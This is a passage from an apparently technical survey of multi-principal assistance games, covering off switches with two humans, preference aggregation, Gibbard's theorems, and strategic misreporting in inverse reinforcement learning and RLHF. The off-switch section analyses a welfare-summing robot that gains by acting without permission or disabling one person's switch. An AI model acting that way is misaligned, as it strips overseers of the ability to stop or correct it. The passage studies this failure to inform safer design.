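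The two MPAG papers also define W differently. The first applies W to the rewards in each state, and the second applies it to each person's total over the whole plan. The two definitions agree when W is a sum, but they can differ under max-min. Suppose one plan gives Ann 1 today and Ben 1 tomorrow, while another gives each of them 0.4 on both days. If the robot takes the minimum each day and adds the results, the first plan scores 0 and the second scores 0.8. If it takes the minimum of the totals, the first plan scores 1 and the second still scores 0.8. Under the second definition, a robot that plans step by step has to keep a running total for each person, which enlarges the hidden state further.

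### Deferring to an off switch

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason. The robot in the game has three choices. It can take an action worth U to the human, whether or not she approves. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. The robot does not know U, but her decision is based on it.

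They prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. The human presses the switch only when the action would be bad for her, and the robot wants only what is good for her, so it gains from letting her decide. Compared with the better of the other two choices, it gains

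Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

Suppose an action is worth +1 or −1 to Ann with equal probability. Acting at once and switching off both have an expected value of 0. If the robot waits, Ann allows the action when it is worth +1 and blocks it when it is worth −1, so the expected value is ½.

Now suppose the action is also worth +5 to Ben, and the robot maximises the sum of their payoffs. Ann still holds the only switch and considers only her own payoff. Acting at once has an expected total of 0 + 5 = 5. If the robot waits, Ann allows the action only when it is worth +1 to her, so the expected total is ½ × (1 + 5) = 3. The robot does better by acting at once, which in this model may mean disabling the switch. Its incentive to defer was +½ with Ann alone and is now −2.

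Ann's decision would still reveal whether the action is good for her, but the total is 4 even when she loses, so by the robot's measure she makes a mistake every time she presses the switch. In discussing humans who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. A robot that maximises the total would have the same reason to keep the switch from Ann, although she is a competent adult who knows what she wants.

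Suppose the action is worth b to Ben, and the robot knows b. The robot defers to Ann if b is between −1 and 1. If b is above 1, it acts without her permission, and if b is below −1, it switches itself off before she can approve. Ann's switch therefore works only when she has more at stake than Ben. The robot also acts without her permission if 100 other people each gain 0.05 from the action, because their gains add up to 5. In a large group, small gains for everyone else can outweigh the most that one person with a switch could lose.

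Giving Ben a say in the decision helps only partly. The table shows the expected total if the robot waits, for three arrangements of the switch. The last row shows the best the robot could do without waiting.

| Who can stop the robot | Ben gains 5 | Ben loses 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 3 | −2 |
| Either of them | 3 | 0 |
| Only both together | 5 | −2 |
| The robot does not wait | 5 (it acts) | 0 (it switches off) |

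If either person can stop the robot, the action goes ahead only when nobody loses, so waiting is never worse than switching off but can be worse than acting. If both must agree to stop it, the robot stops only when both lose, so waiting is never worse than acting but can be worse than switching off. The one-human theorem guarantees that waiting is never worse than either alternative. This also holds for two humans if whoever controls the switch uses it when their combined payoff is negative and not otherwise. When either person can stop the robot, Ben could bring this about by paying Ann slightly more than 1 to allow the action, if such a payment is possible.

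If the robot's estimates are right, a utilitarian might not mind that it overrides Ann, since she would be blocking a gain of 5 to avoid a loss of 1. But people want an off switch mainly in case the robot's estimates are wrong. The robot overrides Ann because it believes Ben gains 5, and her behaviour provides no evidence about that. If the action were worth nothing to Ben, the expected value would be 0 for acting at once and ½ for waiting.

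Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second human to future work. They also suggested that, at the extreme, the human in their game could represent the whole human race. This works only if humanity has a single utility function and somebody presses the switch according to it, and these requirements make the case of several humans hard.

Published analyses of off switches with several humans who disagree are hard to find, and researchers have mostly extended the game in other directions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that it depends on only five statistics. Ann's self-interest might fit this framework as a form of irrationality, but that would be an odd way to describe someone using a switch for its intended purpose. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025)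 gives two reasons why even one human may not be able to rely on deference. An AI agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it will learn her actual preferences. The example with Ben doesn't depend on either reason, since the robot does better to act at once even though it would be certain to learn by waiting whether the action was good for Ann.

A designer might respond by dropping the sum and requiring the robot to obey whoever has authority over it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of risks from AI agents, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. The designer's requirement would stop strangers from using the switch, but Ann and Ben are both legitimate principals. A robot with one principal can usually follow her most recent instruction, but with two, that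 rule would let whoever spoke last decide. The survey concludes that resolving such conflicts is partly a matter of governance, because somebody has to choose whose interests come first.

### Whether each person is better off with the robot

Russell lists two other one-human results in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, the human is never worse off on average with the robot than without it. With two people, this can hold for their total payoff but fail for one of them. If the robot's action lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 5, the total rises by 4, but Ann would be better off without the robot.

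The second result is that a robot that knows nothing about the human's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which increase the number of things she can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies how such help affects other people. It places an assistant and the simulated user it serves in an environment with a simulated bystander, who can also act but whom the assistant is not trying to help. The paper compares the bystander's agency under this assistant and under a reference assistant, holding the user's and bystander's policies fixed. It finds that an assistant aligned with its user can leave the bystander with less agency.

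The bystander in this model never adapts, whereas a real person might learn to avoid or obstruct the assistant. This simplification is meant to show that disempowerment can occur even in the simplest case. A shared robot that gave some weight to the bystander's interests would have a reason not to disempower them, but the one-human result alone does not protect the bystander.

### Learning from choices

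Fickinger and colleagues' first paper also tests whether a robot can learn what is best for a group by watching people choose. The robot faces M options over T rounds. In each round, it either picks an option itself or lets one of the humans pick. It sees which option the human picks but not how much anyone gains from it. Each person's rewards for the M options add up to 1, and the robot aims to maximise the average reward per person. Its regret is how much less reward people receive over all the rounds than the best joint option would have given them.

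Suppose the robot lets people pick for a while, then commits to one option, and that people always pick their favourite. With one human, the regret is zero whatever her preferences are, because even her first pick is the best option. With several humans, the regret grows at least in proportion to T for some preferences. The proposed explanation is that finding out each person's best option is not enough to maximise a group's welfare.

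In the second paper by Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest average value, at 0.4 compared with 0.3 for each of the others, but the robot never sees anyone pick it because it is nobody's favourite. If the robot commits to either favourite, people lose an average of 0.1 per round, which adds up to 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000.

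Watching the two people for longer would not help the robot. If the first person valued the three options at 1, 0 and 0 and the second at 0, 0 and 1, they would make the same picks as before, but the middle option would be worthless to both. A robot that guessed that the middle option was best would lose 0.5 per round.

People's mistakes can help the robot, as they did with annotators who sometimes chose the worse answer. The paper models a person who errs as picking each option with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's value to her and a higher β means fewer errors. If β is 20, the first person picks her favourite about 98.2% of the time and the middle option about 1.8% of the time. A robot that knows β can calculate from this ratio that the middle option is worth 0.2 less to her than her favourite. This evidence disappears as β increases and her mistakes become rarer.

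Other one-human results also depend on there being a single favourite. Fickinger and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues on a robot that helps one person who sometimes makes mistakes but suggests the best option more often than any other. If the robot chooses whatever she has suggested most often, its expected regret stays finite however long it runs. With the two people above, the most frequent suggestion is one of the two favourites, so the regret keeps growing.

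The newer guarantee from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assumes "two cooperative agents who share a common objective". Their learning methods treat choosing a joint policy as a problem with diminishing returns, where each addition is worth less as the policy grows, and measure success against the best joint policy in hindsight. Ann and Ben have no single best joint policy until somebody chooses W. Even then, neither has a reason to learn their part of that policy if a different part would serve them better.

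### Asking for whole rankings

Both MPAG papers propose a fix in which the robot learns each person's full ranking of the options by working with that person. The second paper gives the procedure for N people and M options.

1. In each round, every person picks an option. If she has not picked it before, the robot carries it out and she receives the reward. If she has, she receives nothing.
2. An option earns 1 point from each person who picks it in the first round, ½ from each who picks it in the second, ⅓ in the third, and so on.
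3. After each round, there is a probability of 1 − 2^(−1/M) that the robot stops and chooses an option at random.
4. If it completes all M rounds, it chooses by lottery, and each option's chance is proportional to its points.

With this stopping probability, the robot completes all the rounds exactly half the time. The researchers assume that people prefer to receive rewards sooner, so each person picks her favourite first, then her second choice, and her picks reveal her ranking. Under the lottery, she has no reason to pick in a different order. Each person hands out the same total number of points, and a point adds the same amount to an option's chance whatever anyone else does, so she does best by giving the most points to her favourite. People can gain by manipulating other procedures, and Gibbard's theorem limits how far anyone can prevent this.

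For example, suppose nine people choose among ten options. Each has a different favourite, worth 0.51 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and all nine value the tenth option at 0.49. The tenth option's total value is 4.41, and each favourite's is 0.51. A robot that sees only favourites never learns that anyone likes the tenth option, and if it commits to a favourite, it delivers less than an eighth of the achievable total. With the ranking procedure, the tenth option earns 4.5 of about 26.4 points, so it wins about 14% of the time once the random choices are included. The expected total is then about 1.04, nearly a quarter of the achievable total.

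The improvement is not guaranteed. In the example where one person values the three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option earns 1 point and each favourite earns 1⅓. The expected total value is about 0.661, which is more than the 0.6 from committing to a favourite but less than the 0.667 from choosing at random and the 0.8 from the middle option, which is the best choice. The middle option ranks second whether it is worth 0.4 or almost nothing, so the robot still can't tell that it is a good compromise.

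Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with M options, the distortion is of order √(M log M). The distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total reward and the expected total that the procedure delivers. The result gives the growth rate but omits a constant factor, so the values of √(M log M), about 4.8 for 10 options and 21.5 for 100 with natural logarithms, are not guarantees. Choosing an option at random has a distortion of M, because each person's rewards add up to 1 across the options and the average option therefore delivers 1/M of the largest possible total. If the constant were above about 2.1, the bound for 10 options would be no better than the one for choosing at random.

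A short calculation supplies a constant for this procedure. Let S be the total value of the best option.

- If a person ranks the best option in place r, at least r options are worth as much to her as it is, so she values it at no more than 1/r. She gives it 1/r points, so its points from everyone add up to at least S.
- The points for all options add up to N × H, where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/M. In the lottery, the best option therefore wins with a probability of at least S/(NH), which delivers an expected total of at least S²/(NH).
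- The random choice delivers an expected total of N/M.
- Each happens half the time, and the average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. The expected total is therefore at least S/√(MH).

The distortion is thus at most √(MH), which the table compares with choosing at random.

| Number of options | √(M log M) | Upper limit on distortion, √(MH) | Distortion of a random choice |
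|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 21.5 | 22.8 | 100 |

With 10 options, the procedure always gets at least 18% of the best possible total, compared with 10% for a random choice. With 100 options, it gets at least 4%, compared with 1%. These minimums are for the worst possible preferences, and the total for the nine people above was more than 18% of the best. Both minimums assume that each person's rewards add up to 1, which is false when one person has far more at stake than another.

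Collecting the ranking also takes time and reduces welfare. With 100 options and five people, the robot may have to carry out as many as 500 picks before it holds the final lottery, and the later picks include the options people like least. A household robot choosing among a few dinner menus could manage this. A chatbot choosing among 10,000 candidate answers would need up to 10,000 picks from every user, and the limit on the distortion would be about 313.

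## Whether people gain by misleading a shared robot

In an assistance game with one human, deceiving the robot only hurts the person who does it. Adding a second human changes this. Suppose the office-supplies robot asks Ann and Ben for their θs and then maximises the sum of their utilities. If both tell the truth, Ann says 0.9, Ben says 0.4, and the robot makes 90 paperclips. If Ben claims that his θ is 0, the average of the two reports falls from 0.65 to 0.45 and the robot makes 50 of each. As when he misled it by making two staples, his utility rises from 36 to 50 and the true total falls from 117 to 100. (This is a new calculation from the definitions of the game, not a published result.)

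Ben does prefer staples, so he has lied only about how strongly he prefers them. Any claim below about 0.21 would work if Ann is honest, but she may exaggerate too. If she claims 1, she gets her 90 paperclips unless Ben has claimed 1/9 or less. His best claim is 0 whatever Ann says, because it moves the robot as far towards staples as any claim of his can.

Other people have no such simple strategy. Suppose Cara has θ = 0.5, so 50 of each is worth 50 to her and either alternative is worth 45. If she shares the robot with someone who reports 0.9, she gets 50 of each only by reporting 0.21 or less. If the other person reports 0.1, she has to report at least 0.79, so she needs to guess the other person's report to choose which lie to tell.

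### Gibbard's theorems

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that nearly every way of making a group decision has this problem. He studied game forms, which specify what each person may do and what outcome follows, but not how much anyone likes the outcomes. A game form is straightforward, or strategyproof, if each person always has a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do. He proved that no game form has this property if it has at least three possible outcomes, involves no chance and gives nobody the power of a dictator. Mark Satterthwaite also proved the result for voting rules, which is known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

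Letting a voting rule use lotteries helps only a little. Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that such a rule can be strategyproof only if it is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. A "duple" rule allows only two possible outcomes, and a "unilateral" rule lets only one person affect the outcome. Gibbard (1978) extended the analysis from votes to game forms in general in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*.

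Nobody gains by lying under either exception. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the one you like less can only help it win. If one person decides alone, she has no one else's reports to counter. Honesty also remains the best strategy if the robot picks one of these rules at random and nobody's report affects the pick.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to robots that learn from demonstrations. They treat each person's demonstration as a strategy and the robot's resulting trajectory, its sequence of states and actions, as the outcome. A method for learning from several people is then a game form. If it is straightforward, it must restrict the robot to two trajectories, let one person choose, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues consider none of these acceptable. The theorem applies only if each demonstration is the best one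 for a range of reward functions, not just for isolated cases.

The proposed ranking procedure for bandit-style choices is consistent with the theorem. It amounts to picking a person at random and then one of her options, with lower-ranked options less likely, so only one person affects each draw.

The table applies four rules to Ann and Ben. The figures are new calculations.

| Rule | If both are honest | True total | Can either gain by lying? |
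|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 90 paperclips | 117 | Yes, Ben can |
| Maximise the lower utility | 50 of each | 100 | Not in this example |
| Let Ann or Ben decide, by coin toss | 90 paperclips or 90 staples | 90 on average | No |
| Take the middle of Ann's favourite, Ben's favourite and 50 of each | 50 of each | 100 | No |

The coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 45, while 50 of each would give both of them 50. According to Gibbard's 1977 paper, every strategyproof voting rule except a dictatorship sometimes leaves everyone with a worse lottery than they could have had.

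The theorem doesn't apply to the last rule in the table because that rule assumes restricted preferences. The options lie on a line from staples to paperclips, and nobody likes the middle option least. Ben can change the outcome only by claiming to prefer paperclips, which would move it away from what he wants. The rule gives a total of 100, the same as when Ben lied, so the designer gets honest reports but not the total of 117. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that such restrictions hold for real tasks, since a reward function can have many separate peaks.

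### An attack on inverse reinforcement learning

Fickinger and colleagues show that the difficulty of computing a profitable lie is not a reliable defence against manipulation for a common family of IRL methods, those that match features.

The robot summarises each trajectory by its feature counts φ(τ), such as the number of steps spent on each type of square in a grid. It assumes people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to e^(ω·φ(τ)), where ω is a list of weights, one for each feature. It pools everyone's demonstrations and finds the ω that makes them most likely. With that ω, the model's expected feature counts equal the average counts in the demonstrations.

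A strategic person i who knows the other demonstrations can therefore work backwards. If μᵢ stands for the feature counts he wants from the robot, he should look for a demonstration that minimises

‖φ(τᵢ) − (Nμᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ φ(τⱼ))‖².

Suppose he wants the robot to spend 20 steps on red squares and 10 on blue, and the only other person spent 30 steps on green. His target is twice his ideal minus her counts, which is 40 red, 20 blue and −30 green. He can't spend a negative number of steps on green, so he looks for the possible trajectory closest to that target. In effect, he exaggerates what he likes and what he dislikes.

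Standard methods can find the closest plan in polynomial time. A plan can be written as a table of how often the person takes each action in each square at each moment. The rules of movement put linear constraints on this table, so finding the closest plan is a constrained least-squares problem.

In their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues ran the attack in a grid of 5 by 6 squares with three features and 40 steps. A program played both humans. Human 2 always had the reward weights (0.9, 1, 0). When human 1's weights were (1, 0, 0), human 2 did best with the trajectory that was optimal for her alone. When human 1's weights were (0, 0, 1), the program found a demonstration that was better for human 2 than that trajectory. The results probably differed because in the first pairing human 1 was already steering the robot towards a feature that human 2 valued at 0.9, so human 2 had little to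 correct.

The experiment shows that a profitable lie exists and that a program can find it with little computation, but not that people would find it, because the program knew human 1's demonstration exactly. The first paper describes the solver as heuristic because it targets feature counts rather than human 2's reward directly.

The incentive to lie depends on what the robot does after it has estimated ω. If it simply reproduced the average feature counts, exaggeration would not pay. A person whose reward is a weighted sum of the features would receive 1/N of the value of her own demonstration plus an amount she could not affect, so she would do best to demonstrate what she really likes. But the robot in the first paper goes on to compute the best possible policy for the estimated reward. A small shift in the estimate can then replace the robot's entire plan, just as Ben's claim switched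 the robot from 90 paperclips to 50 of each. (This argument follows from the definitions and is not in the papers.)

### What Tay illustrates

Fickinger and colleagues attribute the racist remarks of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, partly to the conflicting aims of its principals and partly to users knowing that they were training it. This knowledge let users choose messages that would steer Tay, and pranksters succeeded by sending large numbers of extreme messages.

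Fickinger and colleagues compare the extreme messages sent to Tay to the exaggeration in their gridworld, where a person overstates a preference to move a compromise closer to what she wants. The comparison is loose because the pranksters may have wanted the offensive chatbot they asked for, in which case they did not misreport anything. Tay is better evidence that a small group will try hard to influence a shared system when they lose nothing by trying.

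They argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones, because posting profanity from a work account has consequences. But the same consequences could silence people with honest but unpopular views.

### Demonstrations with real consequences

The remedy is an instance of what Fickinger and colleagues call a collegial mechanism. In such a mechanism, people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions that a dishonest demonstration costs them more than it gains. Person i now chooses her demonstration to maximise

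β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))].

The first term is her reward from the demonstration, and the second is her expected reward from what the robot does afterwards. The weight β measures how much the demonstration matters to her compared with the robot's actions. Someone who demonstrates how to cook by making her own dinner has a high β, and someone who answers a survey about recipes has a β near zero.

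Fickinger and colleagues state that if rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, every mechanism is straightforward when β > M. The idea is that a person who gives a demonstration other than her best loses at least 1, which counts as at least β, while the robot can add at most M to her reward.

This is correct when the robot takes one action. But the paper defines M as the most any single step can be worth, so a robot that acts for T steps can provide up to TM. Suppose M is 1, the robot acts for 40 steps, and β is 2. A person then loses 2 by wasting one step of her demonstration. A badly designed robot could serve her for all 40 steps if she wasted the right step, and for none otherwise. If the right step depends on the other person's demonstration, no single strategy is always best for her, even though β is greater than M. If β is greater than TM, here 40, she can't gain from any such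 lie. Even then, a person with two equally good demonstrations can choose between them strategically.

For rewards that are not whole numbers, the published condition is β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward on a step and a lower one. This condition has the same problem with longer trajectories.

In the second paper's gridworld, human 1 was always honest and human 2 was strategic. Honesty became human 2's best choice when β was above about 100, and total welfare then rose significantly. This threshold is hard to compare with the theoretical bounds because the solver weighed β against the squared distance between feature counts, not against the reward that human 2 would get from the robot.

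### How many people could gain by lying

Fickinger and colleagues also estimate how much consequences help when they are too small to guarantee honesty. In their setup, three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. Each person's values for the options add up to 1.

A person can gain by lying only when one of the other two people votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. She gains by lying if her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true of one third of all possible sets of values. If voting for an option also gives her its value once (β = 1), she loses the difference in value between her first and second choices when she lies. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1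 would then gain about 0.07 from the lie and lose 0.1, so she votes honestly. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would gain about 0.12 and lose 0.05, so she still lies.

The second paper reports that one third of all sets of values are manipulable when β = 0 and one ninth when β = 1, a difference of two ninths. The first paper gives this difference, the proportion manipulable by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating it, as one ninth. A direct calculation confirms the second paper's figures.

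### When the robot does most of the work

The protection weakens as the robot contributes more. In the voting example, the share of manipulable values is 1/(3(1 + 2β)) for any β. The table gives the results of this new calculation.

| β | Example | Share of values for which a lie can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ten demonstrations for each robot action | 1.6% |
| 1 | One demonstration for each robot action | 11.1% |
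| 0.1 | Ten robot actions for each demonstration | 27.8% |
| 0.01 | A hundred robot actions for each demonstration | 32.7% |
| 0 | A vote with no direct consequences | 33.3% |

The first paper introduces a similar weight, α, which increases with the number of demonstrations and decreases with the number of times the robot acts. The paper applies Gibbard's 1973 theorem only when α is small. But people want robots because robots can do far more than they can. In the office-supplies game, each person makes two items and the robot makes at least 90. If a robot learns from one afternoon of demonstrations and then works for years, people have a strong reason to mislead it during the demonstrations.

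Longer demonstrations can discourage people from misleading the robot, but the length required grows with the number of times the robot then acts. The first paper proves that if each person picks options for T rounds before the robot acts once, a strategy that is honest in less than a fraction q of the rounds is worse than honesty whenever T > R*/((1 − q)Δ), where R* is the value of the person's favourite option and Δ is the gap to the next best. With R* = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 and q = 0.9, any T above 30 is enough. If the robot then acts every day for a year, the bound rises to 10,950 rounds.

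Consequences also deter a lie only when it requires people to act against their own preferences. Working alone, Ben would make two staples whether his θ was 0.4 or 0, so he can appear to have no use for paperclips without acting against his preferences. A robot that estimates θ from what each person makes, and starts by treating all values as equally likely, would guess 0.75 for Ann and 0.25 for Ben. It would then make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, which loses the same 17 units of total utility as Ben's lie, even though both people were honest.

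### Annotators with something to gain

An annotator who compares two chatbot answers for RLHF gets almost nothing from the comparison, so her β is close to zero. Researchers have therefore begun to study strategic annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers, and notes that standard training implicitly uses a Borda count, which can reward misreporting.

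Of the ten people who share the office-supplies robot, four are like Ann and six are like Ben, and the four like Ann can gain by lying. In the honest Borda count, 90 staples won with 12 points to 10 for 50 of each. If the four claim that 50 of each is their favourite, its score rises to 14 and it wins, which raises each of their utilities from 9 to 50. At least three of them have to lie to change the result. The lie also raises the total utility of all ten people from 360 to 500, because the honest Borda winner was a poor choice. The six people like Ben could respond by ranking 50 of each last. This would make 90 staples win if the four lied, but if the four were honest, 90 paperclips would win, which is the worst result for the people like Ben.

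*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a method that estimates each labeller's reward function and maximises the sum. Answer a scores ½ on each of two features, while answer b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
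|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| **True sum** | **1** | **0.75** |
| Labeller 1's reward if she pretends to dislike the second feature | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Sum with the false report** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

Labeller 1 gets answer b by pretending to dislike something she does not care about. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to protect the worst-off group. If labeller 2 cares equally about both features, honest reports lead to answer a, which is worth ½ to each labeller. When labeller 1 lies, answer a appears to be worth nothing to her, so the method chooses b, which is worth ¾ to her and only ⅜ to labeller 2.

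Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can destroy almost all the welfare that a sum-maximising method would have produced. In their construction, she gains a tiny amount, while everyone else loses everything, by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. But the construction allows her report to be as strong as the preferences of all the other labellers combined. If the method limited everyone to reports of equal strength, one person could not outweigh a large group this way, though she could still tip a close decision.

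### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorems to prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose one labeller is a dictator, meaning that the method always chooses her favourite answer. That answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while a second answer is worth nearly 1 to everybody. The method chooses her favourite, for a total of about 1, when the second answer would have given nearly k.

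For rules that do not use chance, this happens with as few as three answers. For rules that use chance, the proof assumes more answers than labellers, and the result needs some condition of this kind. For example, with 1,000 labellers, ten answers and no negative rewards, picking an answer at random is strategyproof and achieves on average at least a tenth of the best total reward, far more than 1/1,000. The proof also treats every one-person rule as a dictatorship that picks that person's favourite answer, but Gibbard's 1978 definition of a unilateral rule is broader and includes the ranking procedure for demonstrations.

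Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a method that is nearly strategyproof under extra assumptions. It has three steps.

1. The method estimates each labeller's reward weights separately and calculates how uncertain each estimate is.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' weights instead of the average.
3. It chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data.

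A median is robust to exaggeration because it depends only on which side of it each person's weight falls. If Ben's weight is already below the median, lowering it further does not change the median. People can still gain by lying because the estimates contain errors, but this gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per labeller and d is the number of features.

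The method assumes that the robot can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This is false in the office-supplies game, where making more paperclips means making fewer staples. The method also needs a lot of data. One term in the bound on lost welfare is proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. To keep this term the same size as labellers are added, n must grow with the square of k. With 100 labellers and 10 features, getting k√(d/n) down to 0.1 takes ten million comparisons from each person, ignoring constant factors.

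The claim that the method approaches the best policy as more people take part also depends on the median weight being close to the average. Suppose 60% of people mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% like it, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the method would avoid the feature even though it raises total welfare. A bound in the paper implies that such gaps disappear in large groups, but they persist in lopsided populations like this one, however many people join.

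*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds more strategyproof rules by assuming that every question is a choice between two answers and that utilities are weighted sums of known features. If the model settles each question by a vote in which more support for an answer never makes that answer less likely to win, nobody gains by lying. The paper's main example is a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's choice. One model with fixed parameters can reproduce or closely approximate the effects of this rule by answering with the right probabilities, so developers do not need a separate model for each person.

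They prove that a random dictatorship can lose nearly all of the best possible welfare. The worst case is when a small group has very strong preferences and a large majority has weak preferences the other way. They also measured the loss using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (from 2,387 annotators), and it was limited in all four datasets. On the chatbot answers, random dictatorship still left some people worse off than if the model had answered at random, but so did the rule that maximises total welfare.

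Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that standard RLHF has the same average effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and copying her answer, provided training and use involve the same questions. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, they have no reason to lie. This result doesn't conflict with the one on the Borda count because the assumptions differ. When a chatbot chooses the best of many answers, there are three or more options, so Gibbard's theorem applies again. As in the gridworld, people gain less by lying when the system copies the spread of their choices than when it optimises on them.

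Even when there are only two answers, annotators who sometimes choose the one they like less can gain by always choosing the one they prefer. Someone who values A above B by 0.5 chooses A about 62% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If she is one of ten annotators and always chooses A, she raises the model's probability of giving A by almost four percentage points. She does prefer A, but her choices exaggerate how much.

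### Paying for honesty

Economists often deal with misreporting by charging people for the effect of their reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind for feedback to language models. Some adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each person pays the loss that her presence causes everyone else.

The mechanism removes Ann and Ben's reason to lie. Without Ann, the robot would make 90 staples, worth 54 to Ben. With her, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 36 to him, so she pays the difference of 18 and is left with 63. Ben's presence doesn't change what the robot makes, so he pays nothing. If he claims that his θ is 0, the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 31 less to Ann. Ben then pays 31 and is left with 19, less than the 36 he gets by being honest.

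Payments require a common unit for money and utility, which brings back the problem of comparing utility between people. Poor users would also find it harder than rich ones to pay for the same preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for RLHF, and Fickinger and colleagues rule them out in their setting.

Developers already pay annotators, so they could make the payment depend on the answers. The survey mentions peer prediction, which sets each person's payment by comparing her answers with other people's, so that honest answers can earn more even when nobody can check whether they are true. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to combine workers' feedback over many rounds so that honesty earns them more long-term influence or payment than misreporting. Such schemes are better suited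 to workers who want money than to activists who want to change what the model says, since an activist may accept lower pay.

### Whether real people do it

The results on strategic behaviour above come from proofs and simulations. Fickinger and colleagues used programs as demonstrators, and the work by Kleine Buening and colleagues is theoretical. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices, but they assumed those choices were sincere and measured how much welfare each rule would produce. These studies show that people can gain by lying, but they don't measure how often people would lie. Ordinary paid annotators may not know how developers combine their answers and may have no stake in the model's behaviour.

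There is better evidence that annotators' answers are unreliable for other reasons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot from the context, or interpret the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, they found systematic inconsistencies that leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

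These biased errors are unintentional, but they make lying harder to detect because developers cannot easily tell them from deliberate ones. Removing inconsistent annotators could help a manipulator. Someone who answers every question as if her θ were 0 is consistent, so she would pass the filter, and her answers would make up a larger share of the remaining data.
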